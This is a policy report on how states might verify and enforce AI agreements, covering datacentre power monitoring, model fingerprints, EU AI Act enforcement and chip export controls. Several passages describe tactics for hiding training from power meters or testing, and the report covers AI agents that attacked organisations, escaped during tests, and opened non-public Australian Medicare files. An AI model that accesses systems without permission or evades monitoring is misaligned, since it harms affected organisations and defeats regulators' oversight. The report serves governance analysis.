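A meter on the whole building's supply would be less intrusive. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide. They then tested eight ways of hiding training, and the best was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. This concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments,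 training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to almost four times as much computing.

The heavy penalty for cheating makes power monitoring more promising than its detection rate alone suggests. However, all the power data were simulated, and other workloads with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at a real data centre whose owner is trying to defeat it.

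### Checking that a laboratory tested its model

A government could appear to satisfy a testing rule by submitting a weaker model than the one its laboratory planned to use, or by retraining the model after the test. To prevent this, a verifier could compare digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a model's file that change if the file changes. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Nvidia's H100 has such a feature, but Ansari notes that current versions don't support jobs spread across many chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

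Proving that a test took place is easier than proving that the test was good. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, while checking what an AI model can do requires comparable ability. A treaty could reasonably start by requiring verification that approved evaluators ran agreed tests, but a pass should not count as proof of safety, because the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

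A laboratory could also keep a powerful model for its own use. It might train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that it submits for testing. Only a rule that covered training or internal use would apply to the teacher, and a verifier enforcing that rule would again have to check what the chips had computed.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

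*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge national nuclear programmes. It discusses three in detail to illustrate high, medium and low feasibility.

She is most optimistic about the IAEA's database of public information, which automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. It would miss anything laboratories kept secret, but it could help inspectors notice when a company's declarations didn't match its job advertisements or purchases.

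Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Laboratories already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks, and could add reports of incidents or outside audits. But they may stop cooperating when a disclosure would hurt them.

Krawec rates compulsory inventories lowest because no international body has the authority to demand them, although listing the chips in a building is technically simple. National enforcement could partly avoid this political obstacle, since a national regulator could get the authority from its own parliament and share a confidential summary with other governments.

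For the nuclear tools that measure material, the obstacle is the technology itself, since copying a finished model leaves nothing missing from the inventory.

### Who can use each method

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al.) divides ten methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the suspected state's approval and those that depend on rules for hardware. These categories largely determine what each possible enforcer can do.

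| Who checks | What they could use | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state acting alone | Satellites, trade records, informants, intercepted messages | Small or disguised sites, and what visible chips compute |
| A rival state's inspectors, by agreement | Chip counts, cameras, power sensors, interviews | Undeclared sites, and rooms the host keeps closed |
| The host country's regulator | All records and sites it has legal power to examine, including electricity bills and the models themselves | Breaches that its own government wants to ignore |
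| An international inspectorate | The access set out in the treaty, plus intelligence that members share | Undeclared sites that no member reports, and rooms the host keeps closed |

The host country's regulator potentially has by far the best access to evidence, because it can order a company to open its records and can protect employees who report a breach. But other countries cannot easily tell whether it is using those powers against a national champion. A rival's intelligence service has a strong motive to find breaches but poor access to the evidence.

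This makes a combined system more convincing than any one of the four methods. The regulator could do the detailed checking while foreign or international inspectors verified a random sample of its work, as the IAEA does with national nuclear accounts. Satellites and informants would then be used to look for anything the regulator had not declared.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection can reveal too much. This is especially true of AI data centres, where a stolen model could save a rival years of work and an inspector might also learn how to break into the network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme suitable for traffic data might be impractical for "state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula".

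A neutral inspectorate would make it harder for a country to justify refusing inspections. It could choose staff from countries without frontier laboratories and let a host reject individual inspectors, as states can with the IAEA. But a body that stored both countries' secrets would still be a target for intelligence services, so neutral staff would help more if their access to those secrets were limited.

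Hardware can limit what inspectors see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a site. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The design is only schematic, and it wouldn't determine whether the declared work was allowed.

Each side would also have to trust the equipment. Beijing would worry about hidden access in an American chip, and Washington would worry that Chinese engineers had altered it after delivery. Ansari thinks a state could break into individual chips, but that breaking into thousands would be impractical. He worries more about a flaw added during design or manufacture, because it could affect an entire production run. Since nobody can promise that a device will resist every attack, he suggests aiming for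 devices that show signs of tampering, like the IAEA's seals.

Ansari cites an estimate that advanced checks inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Even if work began in earnest at the end of 2026, the system would not be widespread until about 2032 to 2034. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test, in under two years, one version that attaches to existing chips. Until such devices are available, inspectors will have to use physical access in place of many of them, so an early agreement would require the most intrusive inspections.

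Even good devices would need people to inspect them before installation, supervise their calibration and investigate their alarms. A neutral inspectorate could do these jobs without reading a laboratory's code, and this is probably the easiest role for both Washington and Beijing to accept. Countries that import chips would have good reason to reject a device that let foreigners switch off those chips, because it could be used for punishment as well as inspection.

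### Why a fixed limit lapses

Detection also depends on keeping the rule up to date. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations because a model of that size has a dangerous ability. If better methods raise efficiency by a factor of g each year, the amount needed for that ability after t years is

10^24 ÷ g^t.

After two years, the same ability needs about 1.1 × 10^23 operations if the annual gain is 3-fold, or about 2.8 × 10^22 if it is 6-fold. A developer could then build the model the treaty was meant to prevent while staying far below the limit.

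Both rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. A 6-fold annual gain is just above this range, so it is better treated as a fast case than as a forecast. The paper's data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text. The computing needed for a dangerous ability such as hacking could fall at a different rate.

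Governments could write a schedule into the treaty that lowers the limit automatically, but they would have to guess how fast efficiency will improve. Suppose they cut the limit 3-fold each year. If efficiency rose 6-fold a year, the limit would be four times too high after two years. If efficiency rose only 1.8-fold a year, the limit would by then ban training runs with little more than a third of the computing needed for the dangerous ability, blocking useful models for no gain in safety. Someone therefore needs the authority to measure progress and change the limit.

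Each national regulator could revise its own limit, but the limits would soon differ, and every regulator would hesitate to tighten its own before its rivals did. A treaty amendment that every parliament had to ratify could take longer than the two years in the example. An AI agreement could instead allow a two-thirds vote to tighten limits, as the Montreal Protocol does, and still leave enforcement to national regulators. The United States and China would probably demand a veto, which would let either keep an outdated limit in place.

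A lower limit would also be harder to check. Today, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered would need two years to reach the draft's limit. After two years of 3-fold yearly gains, they could produce the banned ability in about 80 days. With 6-fold yearly gains, they would need about 20 days, and the 20,000 unexplained chip-hours in the bookkeeping example would be enough to do it twice. Regulators would then have to track much smaller groups of chips, in buildings that satellites could not identify.

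## How AI and digital rules are enforced now

Governments have not yet agreed on a limit for AI training, but regulators already enforce rules on AI and personal data against companies based in other countries. In 2018 the European Union (EU) left enforcement of its data protection rules to national authorities, while in 2026 it gave its executive, the European Commission, power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models.

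### Data protection and the Irish regulator

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data. Companies can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main European office. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have their main European offices in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases on behalf of the whole EU.

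The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision. Authorities in other affected countries have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where every national authority has a seat. The Board usually decides by a two-thirds vote, and its decision binds the lead authority.

| Case | Investigation opened | Decision announced | Fine | What other authorities changed |
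|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, over what it told users about their data | December 2018 | September 2021 | €225 million | Ireland had proposed €30 million to €50 million |
| Meta, over Facebook data sent to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Ireland had proposed no fine |
| TikTok, over data sent to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530 million | Nothing |

In two of these cases, other countries' regulators forced Ireland to punish a company more severely than it had planned. American companies provide many jobs in Ireland and much of its corporate tax, so the country has a reason to be lenient with them, much as a government does with a national champion. The Data Protection Commission is independent, though, and argued that ordering Meta to stop the transfers was enough. A vote among national regulators corrected the outcome without a central body running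 the whole case. But that vote bound Ireland against its will, so the system is supranational when regulators disagree.

The cases took between 33 and 44 months, and collecting the fines takes longer. In 2024 the Irish Independent found that Ireland had collected a small fraction of the fines it had imposed over the previous five years, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Companies can appeal, and under Irish law a court must confirm a fine before the authority can collect it. For a company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, a €1 billion fine due in five years is equivalent to paying about €620 million today.

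The EU adopted a reform in November 2025 that will apply from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision in a cross-border case, and up to 12 more if the case is complex. These deadlines should speed up the slowest investigations, but a laboratory could start and finish a large training run well within 15 months.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

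Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also cut a company off from the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

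Under the Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can change the threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. The threshold can therefore be updated without 27 national parliaments ratifying each revision. This is possible because the member countries had already agreed to let the Commission make some decisions for them.

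The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. If the laboratory expected to gain $2 billion from an unapproved training run, as in the earlier example, it would still profit even if it were certain to be fined. Losing access to the European market would hurt the laboratory much more, but European businesses would then lose the model too.

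The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express). Its model evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The OPCW has about four times as many staff as the whole AI Office, and the chemical industry it monitors changes far more slowly than AI. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the AI Office's staffing nowhere near adequate.

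### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. In the other, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

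OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests for information, cash.ch reported in October in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked them for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. A request for information is only a preliminary step, though news reports often call it an investigation. The Commission can follow it with its own tests of a model, then an order or a fine. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

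These powers may already have made companies more open. OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so just before the power to fine took effect, which suggests that it influenced them, though both companies also had a scandal to manage. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers point out that the strictest duties still depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing a developer used.

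A legal dispute could limit the whole effort. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during a test but starts to apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

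The Commission's position is sensible policy, but it may not hold up legally. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission, but a company could reply that it never intended to test anything outside its own systems. Judges will probably have to decide. Even if the Commission wins, it could act only after an escape, and the Act would still not require advance approval for a dangerous training run.

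The Commission also depends on Washington. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, The New Indian Express reports, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. The EU had the legal power to evaluate such models, but both the model and its developer were in the United States. A global agency could face the same difficulty.

Fines also carry a political risk. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* reports that in September, EU commissioners were asking whether stricter rules would do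 economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not act too. So the race to be lenient can affect a supranational regulator. The EU is now pressing for a global AI pact, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

### National authorities that do not exist yet

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce their share of the AI Act. A month after the deadline, seven of the 27 were on the Commission's official list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). By April 2026, only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law in place, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026).

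In November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary still had no authority. Another ten had made provisional choices that needed formal approval, according to *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026), in the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The other 11 countries had finished this task, which was the first and easiest.

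EU countries that have decided how to enforce the AI Act have chosen very different approaches. France plans to involve 14 separate bodies, while Poland is building one new institution, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. France's approach draws on regulators who already understand medicine or banking, but a company may not know which of them to answer to. Poland's approach avoids that confusion, but the new institution must compete with AI companies for skilled staff.

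The delay has done limited harm so far, partly because the Commission handles the most capable models itself. EU governments have also postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later. But the bans on certain practices and the duties to label chatbots and deepfakes already apply, and someone has to enforce them in Austria and Hungary. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the countries that are late. These can end with the EU's highest court fining a government, a penalty few other international bodies can threaten.

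The Commission sent its requests within weeks of gaining its powers, when many national governments had not yet decided who would send theirs. But four months is too short to conclude that the Commission works better than the national regulators.

### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had no main office in the EU, so Italy did not have to wait for a lead authority in another EU country to act.

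The block took days instead of years. But Guido Scorza, a Garante commissioner, said the agency had few ways to enforce anything further once the company denied that the law applied, IAPP reported. He described an older case that went worse, in which the Garante fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in Italy. Clearview never responded, paid the fine or deleted the data. No international convention obliges American authorities to enforce an Italian regulator's decision.

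The block also covered DeepSeek's service but not the model behind it. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a programmer in Milan can still run one on a rented server. A national ban is therefore much less useful against a dangerous model than against an app that sends personal data to China.

Companies do cooperate when they want to stay in a market. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in 2025 because it thought DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. Better warnings cost DeepSeek very little, so the outcome is weak evidence that the company would accept a costly order.

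A treaty could fix part of this without creating a regulator. Governments could agree to deliver each other's decisions to companies on their own territory and collect the fines. They already do something similar for many court judgments in private disputes and some tax debts. But the home government would still have to act against its own company, and it might refuse if it thought the foreign rule was a disguised attack on a competitor.

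### The agent in an Australian government system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister told the public on 23 September, at least 12 weeks later. The government may have known earlier, so detection may have taken less time.

No Australian law was written for such a case. In December 2025 the government had decided to rely on existing laws for AI instead of adopting new mandatory safeguards. One of those laws makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to access restricted data without permission. It can apply to acts abroad that have effects in Australia, but prosecutors must prove that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. If the agent chose the portal without instruction from OpenAI's staff, prosecutors would struggle to identify anyone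 who meets that test. The law also defines restricted data as data behind an access control, so files that were just hard to find might not qualify.

Australia's Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in the country, and penalties for serious breaches can exceed A$50 million. But the Act protects personal information, so it would be of little use if the files contained only statistics. Australian officials could also ask the United States to help collect evidence in California, but the inquiry would then depend on American cooperation.

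A duty to report would have been more useful than any of these penalties. OpenAI was best placed to know what its agent had done because it could read the agent's records. But Australia had no general rule requiring a foreign developer to report such an intrusion within a fixed time. The European Commission, by contrast, could ask OpenAI where its agents had affected the EU and fine it for a misleading answer. The incident-reporting pilot Singapore suggested could give Australia and other small markets some of the same information if the laboratories' home governments took part.

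### Chip export controls

The United States alone enforces its limits on chip exports, but they affect companies almost everywhere. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement also applies to chips made in Taiwan, because their design or production relies on American technology. A dealer in Malaysia can therefore break American law by sending such a chip to China without a licence, even if the chip has never been in the United States.

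These controls show how well one determined government can track chips around the world, but not how well states keep an agreement, because China never agreed to them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range shows how little outsiders can see of the smuggling.

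If all 140,000 chips were as powerful as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 83 days. Smuggled chips probably go to many buyers in small batches, which would make such a run much harder. But even the low estimate of 10,000 chips would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations in less than four months, so a treaty that relied on export controls alone would have a serious gap.

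American prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, or less than 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024. Other governments have helped under their own laws. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misleading suppliers about the destination of about $390 million worth of servers. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025.

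The rule has changed with the president's wishes. On the day the Justice Department announced the guilty pleas in the Houston case, which involved Nvidia's H200 chips, Trump said he would let the company sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. An American official could defend both decisions, since a licensed sale lets the government choose the buyer and keep a record. But a foreign government that had tightened its border checks to help Washington could reasonably wonder how long the policy would last.

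On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres outside China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Renting had been an easy way around the controls, because an engineer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia or the Gulf over the internet. To enforce the new limit, American officials will need data centre owners to verify who their customers are, which banks still struggle to do after decades of anti-money-laundering rules.

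Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. If he is right, the United States can withhold chips as a penalty for some years yet, but each penalty gives China another reason to build its own factories.

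### Washington and Beijing without an agency

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced an incident-reporting channel with China and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due by November. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to decide when its own accidents were serious enough to report.

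Such a channel can still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could stop it from retaliating. Both governments would want to make that call. They would have much less reason to report an accident that revealed a secret model or an embarrassing failure, and if the accident caused no damage abroad, the other side might never learn of it.

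The two presidents reached a second understanding in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, VOA reported. By contrast, the White House's written account of a 2024 meeting included an earlier understanding between the two countries that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

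The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the promise in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. If an officer approved an attack by 500 drones and software picked every target, that would seem to satisfy the second version but perhaps not the first. Ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles might break the first version, although few navies would give them up.

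Even a clear promise would be very hard to check. A satellite can show a missile launch, but not whether an officer weighed the decision or pressed a button two seconds after a computer recommended it. The evidence would be in military command records, which neither country will show the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A government might then break its promise without intending to.

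| Arrangement | What could count as a breach | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Hiding a serious incident, once both sides agree what that means | The government that hid it, and its rival if the damage spread |
| Dialogue | Refusing to meet | Both governments, at once |
| Shenzhen understanding | Starting a major operation without a human decision | People in the chain of command |
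| White House accord | Failing to set up the promised controls or audits | The company, its auditor and perhaps the American government |

Both governments may keep the Shenzhen promise anyway, since neither wants its software to start a war. In this, it resembles other agreements that require little. The promise would be harder to keep if one side decided that waiting for a human made its forces too slow, and its rival would probably have no evidence of the change.

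On 29 September, Trump signed the White House accord with six companies on American territory: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press. An auditor inside the company could see far more than a Chinese satellite, so the accord has a better source of evidence than either understanding with Beijing. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored its auditor would break no law.

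American law offers one indirect remedy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when firms broke their published privacy promises. It could try the same argument against a laboratory that advertised safety controls it did not have. Congress could go further and turn the accord's promises into legal duties with penalties. Either step would make the promises enforceable in the United States, but China would still have to trust the auditors or the US government when they said the companies had kept them.
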